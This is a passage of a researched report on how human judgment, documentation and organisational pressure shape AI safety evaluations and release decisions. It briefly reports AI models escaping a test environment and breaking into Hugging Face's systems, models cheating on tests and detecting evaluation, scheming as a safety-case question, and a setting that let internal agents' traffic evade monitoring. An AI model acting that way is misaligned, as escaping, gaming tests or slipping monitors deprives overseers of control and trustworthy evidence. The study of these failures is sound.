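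OpenAI compared the model's written arguments with articles by people, and its voice with human audio clips and conversations. It measured the persuasive effect immediately and again a week later. Under the risk thresholds it had set in advance, the voice results were low risk, while the text results "marginally" crossed from low into medium. OpenAI rated the model's persuasion risk as "Medium" on the published scorecard.

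A reader can follow most of this because OpenAI published the two results, the comparisons with people, and the fact that the text result was close to the threshold. Presumably it then gave the model the higher of the two ratings, which is the cautious choice. Samadi worries that people will repeat the label more widely than the word "marginally". A reader also can't tell from the label and that word whether anyone on the team thought the text result was a fluke, or whether a few more participants would have moved it back to low.

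Leaving out the reasoning matters more when the conclusion is reassuring. In 2025, OpenAI published results for its o3 model on several biology tests, and on most of them the model did roughly as well as human experts or better. The company wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, but concluded that o3 had not crossed that threshold. It didn't explain how it got from the scores to the conclusion, or what scores would have led to a different one.

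Google DeepMind published Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on six multiple-choice tests, without human scores for comparison, and judged that the model didn't yet get people through the key stages of making a weapon. Anthropic gave thresholds for many of its tests of Claude Sonnet 4, but mostly didn't explain what they meant or which tests had determined its decision. Both companies published their results and decisions, but little about how they got from one to the other, which is the comparison step of the formal procedure and involves much of the human judgment.

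Small choices in testing can also change the result. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research skills, giving the model one attempt at each task. It later recalculated the score to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. Both numbers are correct, but a reader needs to know how many attempts the model had before comparing either with a threshold. *Eval Factsheets* (2025) notes that model cards in general include scores but no structured account of how testers obtained them or what assumptions their interpretation rests on.

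Practitioners may have worked out an explanation even if a public document omits it. Under OpenAI's current framework, which is newer than the one it applied to GPT-4o, staff compile test results in an internal report, along with observations that affect how to interpret them. An advisory group then considers all the evidence, including how robust the methods were. Samadi notes that OpenAI openly describes this as holistic judgment. The reasoning may be in the internal report, where outsiders can't check it. Samadi accepts that public documents have to condense the reasoning, and asks only that readers be able to reconstruct the main steps.

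A later change to Anthropic's policy partly answers this criticism. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy requires Risk Reports, in which the company must explain the threats it considered, the evidence about the model's abilities, how well its safeguards work and how much risk remains. Anthropic also concedes that it can't specify in advance exactly which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, and commits instead to making a strong argument for safety, which would put the missing step in writing. Samadi wrote less than a month after the policy came out, so the article can describe what the reports should contain but not how well Anthropic follows the policy. Samadi's list of the reports' contents doesn't include disagreements among staff or tests that the company considered and dropped.

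Developers can write more than they usually do. Staufer and colleagues scored four Google DeepMind documents from 2024, and the documents' average scores ranged from 0.56 to 1.44 out of 2. They included some of the least and most detailed accounts in the sample.

### What fuller records would cost

Staufer and colleagues want more thorough reports but concede that writing them takes time from evaluators who already have too little. A small organisation with a week to test a model might reasonably prefer to spend another day testing rather than writing. In Heger and colleagues' study, the one detailed form took most of a working day and covered a single dataset.

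Some participants thought that records saved time overall. An engineer told Chang and Custis that being able to look back at earlier work "saves us a lot of time", and one of Heger and colleagues' participants wanted documentation to "keep me from being interrupted". But Winecoff and Bogen point out that the people who write a record are often not the ones who benefit from it. Several of Chang and Custis's participants reduced the effort by keeping rough notes as they worked and tidying them up later. Such records are also likely to be more accurate than ones written afterward, when people have forgotten their reasons and have to reconstruct them. Some companies require documentation before a launch review, though this may or may not change anyone's decision.

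It is harder to assess whether documentation rules make practitioners less candid. A tester who expects outsiders to read her notes may leave out her unease, so a rule that demands fuller records could produce longer but less honest ones. None of these studies tested this. The remarks about bad publicity in Reuel and colleagues' interviews are consistent with the concern, as is one participant's view, in the study by Heger and colleagues, that listing a dataset's past uses could "stifle creativity". The participant who saw datasheets as protection from discipline gives a reason to doubt it. Reuel and colleagues propose legal protection for developers who report in good faith, which would help only if fear of legal trouble or bad publicity is a large part of the problem.

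A company could also keep a frank internal file and publish a shorter version. Winecoff and Bogen distinguish documentation from transparency because a complete record doesn't have to be public. But engineers may not put more effort into private records. One of Heger and colleagues' participants thought that some of the 51 questions were "too heavy" for a dataset that stayed inside the company, and that only datasets for outside use needed full answers.

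Lack of time is a good explanation when a team doesn't record where 2 billion rows of data came from, but a poor one when it leaves out a disagreement. The strongest objection to a conclusion and the team's reason for overruling it would usually fit in two sentences.

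## How do rank, deadlines and managers affect the judgment?

Someone who overrules a tester's objection to a release is likely to be more senior than the tester and to have a deadline to meet. The interviews with red teamers in China include some of the bluntest accounts of this. Interviews with responsible-AI staff, which go back to late 2019, describe similar pressure on people who mostly review other teams' products rather than attack them.

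### Testing a finished product

Eleven participants in the study by Ren and colleagues said red teaming began after developers had built the software, and four said it began just before public release. If the two groups don't overlap, they account for everyone in the main study.

Serious flaws cost more to fix when testing happens late. A company can often fix a rude answer by adding a line to the chatbot's instructions, but fixing a flaw in the system's architecture may mean rebuilding something that managers have already paid for and promised to customers. Ren and colleagues argue that this sets an unspoken limit on what testers may criticise, because a finding about the basic design would delay the product.

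*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 25 people, 21 of whom worked on responsible AI, and about 40 hours spent at talks, conferences and webinars in 2022. Responsible-AI staff complained that product teams often came to them after training a model and shortly before deploying it, which led to a scramble if the review found a problem. One interviewee, called Gabriel in the paper, thought most of the annoyance would disappear if reviewers joined early, and wondered why teams came to them so late.

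A launch date can also be fixed before the review begins. Between February and July 2023, Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer interviewed 26 people who had worked on AI ethics at eight technology companies (*Minimum Viable Ethics*, 2024). One of them, an applied scientist at a company with well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures, joined a high-priority launch and was told that the product would ship in three months. The scientist was also told "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think," and then "Do your best." The scientist could still improve the product, but no finding was going to stop the launch.

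### Letting the defenders win

In many tests a red team attacks the system and a blue team, which often includes the developers who trained the model, defends it. One of Ren and colleagues' participants, a contract red teamer, remembered his boss implying at the start of a test that the red team shouldn't be too harsh, then hinting on the fifth day that they should let the blue team win to save trouble later. The paper doesn't report whether the team held back, so the story is good evidence of pressure but weak evidence that the pressure changed the result.

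Another contract red teamer worked on weather-prediction software. His team got in through a back door and paused the sensors linked to the AI system. The team also produced fake reports of weather disasters, which leaders at first thought might attract attention on social media. Later the leaders were furious and ordered the team to stop its attacks, and several hinted that its methods were unsustainable. According to the red teamer, the defenders could not fix the flaw.

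Ren and colleagues read this as an organisation protecting itself from a finding that threatened its whole design. The red teamer's remark that the leaders wanted the blue team to win supports this interpretation. But his team had paused sensors, and if those sensors were feeding a live forecast, a careful manager would also have stopped the attack. The paper doesn't report what the organisation did about the flaw afterwards, which would help to know.

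These two men were the only contract red teamers in the study, and both described leaders who wanted the defenders to win. The in-house accounts were milder. A woman who tested an app for trying on clothes and makeup said everyone came under pressure when early results fell short of Apple's App Store requirements. People joked that the product director and the red team were always on opposite sides. Contract testers may come under more pressure because the organisation they embarrass is also their customer, though two cases are too few to be sure.

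Low rank makes pressure harder to resist. On one government project, six junior red teamers faced a blue team of seventeen senior engineers. Another red team consisted of four part-time interns. The red teamer whose boss had dropped hints said that being outnumbered put his team under constant social pressure. His team needed large amounts of convincing misinformation to feed to models, so he started using ChatGPT to turn one false story into many versions. After his colleagues adopted the method, he said, the red team began to lead the exercises.

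Managers also decide who does the most unpleasant work. A woman who tested AI for an e-commerce company said that women had gradually taken over all its red teaming of AI-generated pornography. Men who found the work uncomfortable had left or moved to other tasks, and managers thought women were less likely to quit. Most of the companies in the study offered no formal psychological support. Someone who has labelled such images for months might judge them differently from a new reviewer, but Ren and colleagues didn't compare people's labels.

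### Working from a list

Managers can also influence a judgment by deciding what testers will look for. One participant worked for a social media platform whose AI system writes comments under users' posts. Each of the four people on his team monitored a different set of banned keywords, and their discussions didn't go beyond those keywords. An outside expert who tested a government chatbot received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms compiled by government agencies and firms that monitor online opinion. His team wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would reproduce any of the terms.

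A list of banned terms makes the result easy to check, because each term either appears or doesn't. But it misses any harm that can't be reduced to a term. A chatbot could advise a depressed teenager to stop taking his medication without using any of the listed words.

A woman at an e-commerce company said her employer did no more for safety than it had to. Safety violations were common in the industry and regulators were unlikely to single the company out, so it put shareholders first. She said it would avoid being the least compliant company but would "aim to be the second least", since the safest company would have to give its customers a worse experience. People at the company seem to have understood the evidence but decided how much safety they wanted by looking at competitors. That standard can fall without anyone choosing to lower it, because if the least compliant company gets worse,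 the second least compliant can too.

She also thought that market leaders such as Microsoft and Baidu had the money and computing power to spend on security, while companies trying to catch up cared mainly about avoiding mistakes and keeping their users. *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (2026), a comparison of four organisations, also links competition to greater pressure to deploy quickly and less room to escalate concerns. All four had public commitments to responsible AI and established governance frameworks.

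Other participants described more conscientious work. An engineer on a therapy chatbot said that when a test user showed signs of distress, his team contacted the person and arranged for a counsellor to follow up, and saw this as its duty. Two university researchers said that people in their position often report problems directly to regulators, since they have less to lose than a company would.

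### Knowing the system too well

Red teamers can also miss problems without any pressure from above. One university researcher said that people who know how developers trained a model tend to look for the weaknesses that the training suggests, where the blue team has already prepared defences. The expert who tested the government chatbot said that a manager told the red team to use its imagination and skip any attack already documented online, because the engineers would have fixed it. Skipping those attacks saves time if the manager is right, but the team could have checked quickly by trying a few of them.

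Relying on experts instead of users can have a similar effect. The makers of the therapy chatbot brought in psychologists to guide its training. The psychologists' questionnaires were sound, but many users were confused or dissatisfied when an AI system sent them, and people grew impatient with long ones, so the team shortened them. Few red teamers drew on research about users. When Ren and colleagues asked them whom they were trying to protect, they gave answers as broad as "only consumers".

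Automated tools could in principle widen the search. Eleven of the 15 participants in the main study had high hopes for such tools but didn't rely on the ones available, which they described as inaccurate or unsuited to their needs.

### Resistance, mediocrity and inertia

Ren and colleagues group these accounts into three organisational dynamics:

- Resistance occurs when red teamers find a serious flaw and the organisation refuses to make the change it requires, as in the weather project.
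- Mediocrity (the paper spells it "mediocracy") occurs when the organisation is willing to deal with harms but removes only the worst of them, often to satisfy a regulator.
- Inertia occurs when red teamers find few problems because habits and close working relationships discourage a hard look, even though the system isn't safe.

The paper also discusses policy-practice and means-ends decoupling, but doesn't match them to the three dynamics. Resistance comes closest to policy-practice decoupling. When a company announces safety tests and then asks its testers to be lenient, its own managers are preventing staff from carrying out the policy. If the managers let the test run but ignore the result, this is closer to means-ends decoupling, because staff have done the testing without making anyone safer.

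Inertia is the clearest example of means-ends decoupling, since people do the work sincerely and still miss the danger. Whether mediocrity is also an example depends on what the organisation was trying to achieve. Checking thousands of terms fell short if the purpose was to protect users. But if the purpose was to avoid a penalty, as at the e-commerce company, the practice may have worked as intended, and only the company's public claims about safety did not match it.

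The three dynamics also overlap. Ren and colleagues define mediocrity as a weak response to harms that people have already found, but their main example is a keyword list, which limits what people find in the first place and so resembles inertia. They propose involving red teamers throughout development, when changes are easier to make, and doing more research with users, including malicious ones. Early involvement would help most with resistance, because managers have less to lose by accepting a finding. It could make inertia worse if red teamers spend even longer working beside the developers.

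### Launches, metrics and reorganisations

Rakova and colleagues give the earliest picture of these pressures on responsible-AI staff, from late 2019. Organisations most commonly acted on ethical concerns only under outside pressure, and bad publicity was the strongest pressure. Some staff used this by asking in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out. Several said people listened to their concerns because they themselves were senior. A data scientist who volunteered for responsible-AI work had seen ethical problems, but more senior people made the decisions and "weren't open for scrutinization".

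Ali and colleagues found much the same about three years later and described the obstacles in more detail. A former engineer, called Morgan in the paper, said that sometimes no vice-president would support the ethics team if it got in the way of somebody's launch. Another interviewee, Sam, stressed that product teams weren't hostile. They were under pressure to get the product out and said they had no time.

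Another obstacle was the demand for numbers. Technology companies often set priorities by a few measures, such as revenue or monthly users, which staff call North Star metrics. James, an intern, worked at a company whose business depended on keeping people engaged. His team had to show that the harm from the company's AI products outweighed the loss from restricting them. He never saw evidence that strong, so the company kept its priorities. When evidence is unclear, the outcome depends heavily on who has to prove their case, and here that was the people worried about harm.

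Engineers wanted numbers too. When one interviewee recommended tools that compare a model's performance for different groups of people, engineers asked whether they had to score 80% or 85%. Often there was no good answer. The question was reasonable because an engineer with a deadline needs to know when to stop, but a number chosen to answer it could easily become the definition of fairness.

Frequent reorganisations also made the work harder. James had three bosses during a three-month internship and couldn't find out which projects other people had already tried. A written record would have preserved some of that knowledge. Staff who relied on goodwill lost the relationships they had spent time building, which a record would not have preserved.

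These conditions made it risky for individuals to object. Dave, who had started the AI ethics work at his previous company, left partly because he expected that he would discover a serious problem near launch and have to become a whistleblower without protection. He said that people in this position often aren't senior enough to make such decisions. Several participants said the risk was greater for people from marginalised groups, who were also more likely to feel a duty to speak up.

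### What changed after 2019

Formal review seems to have become more common and more powerful. In 2019, a few of the organisations that Rakova and colleagues studied had review processes that looked for problems in advance. A small minority of participants told Ali and colleagues about mandatory assessments, some of which included a committee that had to approve sensitive products. In 2023, seven of the 26 people interviewed by Ahlawat and colleagues described defined release procedures. Some said that senior leaders read the documents closely enough to question evidence that looked cherry-picked. In a 2025 study of advocates, one participant said of a review committee, "you've got to meet this minimum bar, or you cannot ship". None of these studies returned to the same companies, so the differences may partly reflect who agreed to talk.

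Stronger procedures didn't give responsible-AI staff control over products. Ahlawat and colleagues found that these staff had much more say over identifying and measuring problems than over fixing them. Measuring a problem rarely conflicts with a product team's goals, but fixing it may take time or mean removing a feature. One participant, whose team had built a fairness measure into the company's system for testing product changes, said that building the measure was one thing but "having people take action on it is another."

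When these staff won changes, they usually presented the problem as a matter of regulation, product quality or crisis. This is the "minimum viable ethics" of the paper's title, a play on "minimum viable product", the simplest version of a product that a company can release. Problems that fit none of these descriptions rarely got priority. Bad publicity and legal compliance could already prompt organisations to act in 2019, and four years later staff still needed a threat or a business reason to win changes.

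Some participants said that sympathetic executives had used their rank to push for fixes that product leaders opposed. But that support was fragile. Several participants lost their jobs in layoffs, before or after their interviews, and others worried that their teams could suddenly be eliminated.

### Fourteen ways of speaking

*RAI Advocacy* (Duran, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2025) examines how people without much authority try to persuade colleagues. The researchers interviewed 22 self-described advocates of responsible AI. Sixteen worked at one large technology company, where two of the researchers also worked. Only eight of the 22 had responsible AI in their job descriptions. The researchers identified five challenges and fourteen strategies for dealing with them.

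| Challenge | Strategies |
|---|---|
| Colleagues don't know about responsible AI | Speak up at the right moment; use worrying examples; build an audience and adapt to it |
| Colleagues don't see how it applies to their case | Show its business value; point to existing policies; appeal to values that people already hold |
| Colleagues see advocates as opponents | Sound like a partner; stress shared goals; avoid the vocabulary of responsible AI; talk through how the whole system might fail |
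| Nobody is sure whether a product has a problem | Gather views from different specialists; use short, concrete documents |
| Nobody is sure how to fix the problem | Accept small improvements; rely on a network of allies |

Many of these strategies are ordinary office diplomacy. One advocate opened by telling product teams, "I'm not here to block you." Another showed executives a table of 50 tasks, all marked red, because they were used to seeing progress presented that way. A third told a team that it had already reduced a risk by choosing not to run AI on confidential emails, which made responsible AI look like something the team did anyway.

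One advocate worked with their managers to build a business case for a change, based on what customers wanted, but the executive who heard it kept treating it as an accusation that the technology was racist. Other advocates described exhaustion and managers who repeatedly refused their requests, and some became more selective about whom they worked with.

The six participants from other organisations described very similar experiences, so the pattern probably isn't limited to one company. But the researchers found these six through referrals from earlier participants, who may have recommended people like themselves. The interviews also took place when American policy was friendlier to responsible AI, and advocates who relied on that policy may now find it harder to persuade their managers.

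### Judgment, wording or effect

Under pressure, a tester might come to believe that a doubtful system is safe, keep her doubts but describe them more mildly, or state them plainly and find that they change nothing.

The strongest evidence is that pressure reduces the effect of a judgment. The applied scientist who had three months knew in advance that no finding would stop the launch, and the weather team found a flaw and received an order to stop. Similar accounts come from different countries, jobs and years. These people hadn't necessarily changed their minds, and many could still say exactly what they thought was wrong.

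There is also direct evidence that pressure changes how practitioners word their concerns. Kate, an interviewee in Ali and colleagues' study, very rarely said "fairness" or "ethics" to product teams and instead offered to help them make a better product. Rakova and colleagues heard practitioners argue that fixing a problem before launch was cheaper than fixing it afterwards. The advocates Duran and colleagues interviewed deliberately avoided the vocabulary of responsible AI, and one talked about good design for users instead.

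Softer wording may get a problem fixed when a blunter warning would not, but it can also make the problem look less important. Suppose a voice assistant misunderstands 4% of all requests, but 20% of those from speakers of one dialect, who make 5% of the requests. This is severe as a matter of fairness, because the assistant fails these speakers more than six times as often as everyone else. It looks smaller if a reviewer calls it a quality problem, because bringing their error rate down to everyone else's would lower the overall rate only from 4% to about 3.2%. A product manager might reasonably start with a cheaper fix that lowers the overall rate by a full percentage point, and a reviewer who had used the language of quality to get a hearing would find it hard to argue that the dialect should come first.

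It is much harder to establish whether pressure changes what people believe. Several responsible-AI staff in Ahlawat and colleagues' study thought their job was to supply information and that they lacked the background to make the final decision about a product. One was frustrated when teams compromised on ethics to move faster, but thought product managers should decide because a model also has to be useful and affordable. This may be a sensible view of the job, or the staff may have come to hold it after losing many arguments.

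Pressure can also affect what practitioners believe by limiting the evidence they see. A red team that would have found eight flaws in ten days might have to stop after five days, having found three. Its report of three flaws would be accurate, but both readers and the team itself might conclude that the system is fairly sound. The keyword lists could have the same effect, because testers who find no banned terms have some reason to feel reassured.

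Interviews are a poor way to detect a change in belief. People can report being overruled or choosing their words carefully, but someone whose opinion shifted under pressure will probably describe the new opinion as her own. A better test would give two groups of reviewers the same mixed results and tell only one group that the product launches tomorrow. None of these studies did this, so the shortage of evidence that deadlines change people's minds isn't a reason to think they don't.

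### Mostly one side

Nearly all of this evidence comes from people who felt the pressure, not from those who applied it. Ren and colleagues interviewed one product manager responsible for red teaming, but not the boss who hinted or the leaders who stopped the weather test. Rakova and colleagues recruited people who worked on or advocated responsible AI, as did Duran and colleagues. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 professionals, and many declined because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice. Those who agreed to take part may have been unusually frustrated or unusually secure in their jobs.

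Some managers may have considered the objection and decided that the product's benefits outweighed it, or thought the reviewer was asking for certainty nobody could provide. Ahlawat and colleagues note that the harms their participants worried about were often speculative and hard to measure. Product teams sometimes resisted fairness work because they expected it to make models less accurate. Dave said it didn't in practice, but the engineers might have disagreed.

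Ali and colleagues interviewed a director at a large technology company, whom they call Siva. He said he had never needed the fairness team. He also said that each team had its own standards, that the company reviewed its launches, and that fairness problems rarely surfaced because the company was well managed. Academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms. His account shows how a manager can see no conflict between deadlines and safety, perhaps because no one has told him about one.

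The researchers also wrote to ten product managers they knew at large technology companies. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible-AI team at their company. Six acquaintances are a tiny sample, and some may have worked on products that used little AI. If their experience is common, some concerns fail without being overruled, because they never reach the person who could act on them.

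## What is known about judgments inside the frontier laboratories?

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published an independent interview study or ethnography of how staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or their close competitors make safety decisions. The available evidence consists of a handful of interviews with unnamed developers, remarks by outside testers, press reports and the companies' own documents. Much of it is second-hand, and many of the people who supplied it have a stake in how the decisions look.

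Studying safety judgments from inside a frontier laboratory is possible in principle. For *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026), a researcher spent 12 weeks as a member of a team developing a language-model system, taking part in meetings and informal discussions. The researcher could observe the reasoning behind decisions as well as the decisions themselves, while the criteria for evaluating the system were still changing. But the study was about how developers involve outside specialists, and the team was not deciding whether a frontier model was too dangerous to release.

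Other interviews with AI safety specialists have covered different topics. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) was meant to capture ideas too vague or intuitive for a survey, but its questions were about the future, such as what the first human-level AI will look like. Shazeda Ahmed and her colleagues at Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, were studying how people work in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. Two of those colleagues also worked on the "minimum viable ethics" interviews. Their study is closer to the subject of this section, but the centre's notice describes it as in progress and gives no findings.

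### Four people who work for developers

The most useful independent interviews are in *Under the radar?* (2024), a report by the Ada Lovelace Institute in Britain. The institute interviewed 16 people about how companies evaluate foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. Four worked for companies that develop such models and had helped to build or oversee evaluations. Another four came from independent evaluation organisations, and the rest were six academics, a consultant and a person from a government body.

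An independent evaluator said that many companies run evaluations without a clear goal or a set of acceptable results, so what happens next depends on executives' "subjective judgements". An employee of a developer described evaluations more favorably, as one part of a broader, holistic assessment. Both accounts could describe the same process, because in each a senior person looks at the results and decides what to do without a rule that links scores to actions.

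The same employee said that some companies had a culture of wilful ignorance and avoided evaluations so that nobody could hold them accountable if flaws came to light later. Avoiding evaluations would be a more serious problem than writing a bad report, because a test that nobody ran leaves no result to discuss or record. But this is one person's claim, and the employee may have been talking about competitors.

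An employee of another developer said that companies are often reluctant to document the decisions they make while running evaluations because they fear liability. This remark partly fills a gap, since the documentation studies contain no such testimony about dangerous capabilities. But it is about companies in general and doesn't describe a specific case in which someone left a doubt out of a file. Other interviewees wanted these details written down so that knowledge wouldn't be lost when staff left.

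Participants knew of cases in which evaluations had led developers to adjust training, add safeguards or restrict who could use a model. Three interviewees mentioned that OpenAI had delayed GPT-4 for red teaming and safety work. The Ada Lovelace Institute nevertheless concluded that worrying results rarely slowed development much, and almost never stopped it. That conclusion rests on a small set of interviews and on public examples. It may be too harsh, because outsiders are more likely to hear about a model that a company released than one it quietly dropped.

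Several interviewees saw promise in safety frameworks, which were new at the time. One expected them to make it easier for staff to question a decision, since they could point to a standard the company had published. Others thought the standards were too loose to settle anything. One said the real test would come when a company had to halt a potentially dangerous project because of its own evaluation. Some doubted that any company would do more than delay a release.

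In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI says it temporarily slowed model development as a result, at great cost. But it did so only after an attack on another company, so the episode is weak evidence of how OpenAI's leaders would weigh a worrying score on its own.

The institute's interviews are also old. They took place between December 2023 and April 2024 (the publication gives two different sets of dates), before Google DeepMind had published its first safety framework. The four employees it interviewed can't represent the industry, and the institute doesn't name their companies. Their accounts are good evidence that some insiders thought executives made release decisions at their own discretion, but weak evidence of how any frontier company decides today.

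### A shared background

Judgments also depend on what people believed before they saw any results. Ahmed and her colleagues examined one source of those beliefs in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, published in *First Monday*. They argue that overlapping groups interested in effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good), the very long-term future and threats to human survival have merged into a single "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge.

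The researchers looked at four places where this community forms and spreads its ideas: web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions. They open with an imaginary student who joins a university reading group, follows online debates about the future of AI, and takes a job building language models at a technology company. In the evenings she reads papers that people from the same forums have posted, and she eventually realises that the community that shaped her career decisions is also influencing companies and governments.

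If many safety staff have followed a path like this, their shared background could affect how they read unclear evidence. Colleagues who all learned to worry about biological weapons and deceptive models may quickly agree that a borderline result in biology needs another month of testing, while nobody asks for more time to study a chatbot's effect on lonely users. Their agreement would look like independent confirmation, although they had learned what to worry about from the same sources. But a shared background also gives people a common vocabulary, which can make it easier to say exactly where they disagree.

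*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* can't show which of these happens, because it studies the AI safety community, not the decisions of any company. It deliberately describes that community in depth and leaves out parallel ones, such as researchers who focus on present-day harms, so it doesn't measure how many people in a laboratory belong to each community.

### What outside testers say

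Journalists have covered more recent events, mostly through outside testers who evaluate models for the companies. In July 2026, soon after the Hugging Face attack, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some testers were getting far less time with models before release, in some cases days instead of weeks. Researchers often had to share a single access point with other testers and reached its request limit before they could finish a thorough test.

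Less time means weaker evidence, and the UK's AI Security Institute has described how. In AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an account of its first year, the institute divides its tests into three levels:

- Automated tests take a few days to run, or one to two weeks including checks and reporting.
- Standard tests take one to two weeks, and add work by hand and some red teaming by experts.
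- The most intensive tests take several weeks, and can include trials that compare people who have the model with people who don't.

A tester with five days could run only the first level, and the institute warns against drawing strong conclusions from automated tests alone. The division into levels was still a plan for how testing should eventually work. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) similarly concludes that outside evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones or rerun those that failed.

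Limits on requests probably have a similar effect. An independent testing team close to its cap may give the model one attempt at each task instead of several, a choice that made a large difference to Google DeepMind's score on AI research skills. The developer then receives a low score that looks reassuring, and someone has to judge how much of it is due to the cap rather than the model.

Giving testers more time also has drawbacks. It can delay a release, and it takes up the company's staff time. The model may change a good deal in its last weeks of development, so testers who start early may examine a version that the public never uses.

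Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that companies give testers access voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side". He thought this led to the short deadlines and limited access. The contract red teamers in China were in a similar position. Chan also said that models increasingly cheat on tests and recognise when someone is testing them. An evaluator then has to guess how the model would behave if it didn't detect a test, and more testing of the same kind won't remove the guesswork.

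One story in the article is a rare account of reasoning inside a frontier company, though it comes from someone who disagreed with that reasoning. A client asked Chris Canal, who runs the AI evaluation company EquiStamp, for a harder version of a cybersecurity benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious flaws that nobody had made public. Canal thought the responsible approach was to buy knowledge of such flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each. A frontier company told him that its model could simply use the open internet to find new ones. If his account is accurate, someone at the company saw this ability as convenient, while Canal considered it dangerous. The article doesn't say how senior this person was or whether the company went ahead.

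The testers' complaints are credible because several of them agree and because the institute's own timings show why a few days aren't enough. But most of the testers who complained did so anonymously, and testers have an interest in longer contracts and better access. They also see only what happens before the results reach the company, so a tester might never learn that their warning changed a release.

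Earlier reporters spoke to people inside the companies. The Ada Lovelace Institute describes how Google first slowed the release of some AI systems over ethical concerns and later reportedly set such concerns aside to launch its own models, citing a 2023 Bloomberg article based partly on accounts from Google employees. It also claims that at least one developer may have been manipulating tests to make its model look less capable of harm, citing a 2024 TIME article about staff who feared that safety was an afterthought. Reports like these can reveal pressure that no company would announce. They are less useful for reconstructing a judgment, because they rarely include the test results, who argued for which conclusion, or the winning side's reasons. Employees who are content with how their company makes decisions also have less reason to contact a journalist.

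Researchers may be unable to quote even experts who agree to talk. Staufer and colleagues interviewed ten people about evaluation reports but dropped two who spoke off the record from the final analysis, because the researchers couldn't confirm in time what they were allowed to attribute.

### What companies write about themselves

Safety frameworks at least show where a company has left room for judgment. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of twelve developers against 65 criteria adapted from aviation, nuclear power and other high-risk industries. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

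The researchers found that most developers describe important actions, including a pause in development, with phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate". Often it isn't clear who has the final say or who can veto a decision. OpenAI is more explicit: its leadership decides whether to go ahead. The median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Several developers measure the risk of their models against what competitors have already released, a standard that can fall in the same way as the e-commerce company's aim of being the second least compliant.

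A phrase like "as appropriate" allows two opposite decisions to comply with the framework, so outsiders can't tell from the text which one the company will choose. Such wording may still be reasonable while the science is young. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they scored written commitments, which may be stronger or weaker than practice. A company might have a careful review process that it never describes, or its staff might ignore the impressive one it has published.

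Some companies go further and treat their employees' impressions as evidence. NVIDIA's framework includes interviews that bring out engineers' intuitive understanding of a system. This makes sense if engineers know things about a system that no test measures. An interview can also turn vague unease into a claim that colleagues can check. Much depends on who conducts the interview, because an engineer talking to her own manager a week before launch may describe a different intuition than she would to a stranger.

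Anthropic's 2026 system cards cite surveys of its staff on whether a model could do a junior researcher's work. The question matters for the company's judgment about the automation of AI research. Benchmarks are a poor way to answer it because a researcher has to notice when an experiment is pointless, not just run it. People who have worked with a model for months have evidence about this that benchmarks don't provide.

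Such a survey is still hard to interpret. If a company asks a random sample of 20 researchers from a large staff and all 20 say the model can't do the job, as many as 14% of the staff could still disagree. A company will more likely ask the people who use the model most, which is a better way to find informed opinions but doesn't show how the rest would answer. The proportion may not matter anyway, because one person who has spent a month giving the model a junior colleague's projects might know more than 19 people who use it to fix code.

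Respondents also have reasons to answer "no". Some own shares in the company, and a "yes" could trigger stricter rules that slow down their own work. Others may dislike the idea that a model could replace the colleagues they supervise. Follow-up questions can also bias the result. Suppose three of the 20 say "yes", then change their minds when a manager asks what they meant. They may have misread the question, but if nobody asks the other 17, the result can only move towards "no". Passi and Jackson saw the same one-sided questioning at DeepNetwork. A company can avoid this by asking everyone the same follow-up questions and publishing the first answers beside the final ones.

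### What outside reviewers have seen

Some companies now give outsiders more than time-limited access to a model, for example by letting them review a finished argument about its risks. METR has reviewed an Anthropic risk report, and a group led by Barrett published lessons in April 2026 from an external review of a Google DeepMind safety case, according to the references in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026). A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. This one concerned whether a model was unable to scheme, which means pursuing hidden aims while appearing to cooperate.

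A reviewer of such a document can judge whether the conclusion follows from the evidence. This is valuable because published reports usually leave out the reasoning that connects the two. But the reviewer sees the argument only after its writers have settled on it, and even a well-written document need not mention team members who thought the evidence pointed the other way.

Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, define embedded assessment as giving independent evaluators employee-like access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents, usually in the company's offices. They describe two cases so far and propose a minimum standard for future ones.

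| Assessment | Time | What it covered | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, March 2026 | One person for three weeks | Part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents | Covered a narrow range of activity |
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, July and August 2026 | Six days on site | How OpenAI's agents behaved in the Hugging Face attack | Evaluators could not query the model involved or directly access relevant infrastructure data |
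| Proposed minimum | Continuous, with public reports at least every three months | Monitoring of internal agents, their security controls and permissions, and whether models behave as intended | Release decisions are not among the areas listed |

During the visit to Anthropic, METR's outside evaluator found that changing a single setting made the system misclassify traffic from internal agents, so the company was much less likely to monitor it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. People who knew the system well had not noticed it, much as Ren and colleagues' red teamers could miss problems because they knew how developers had trained a model.

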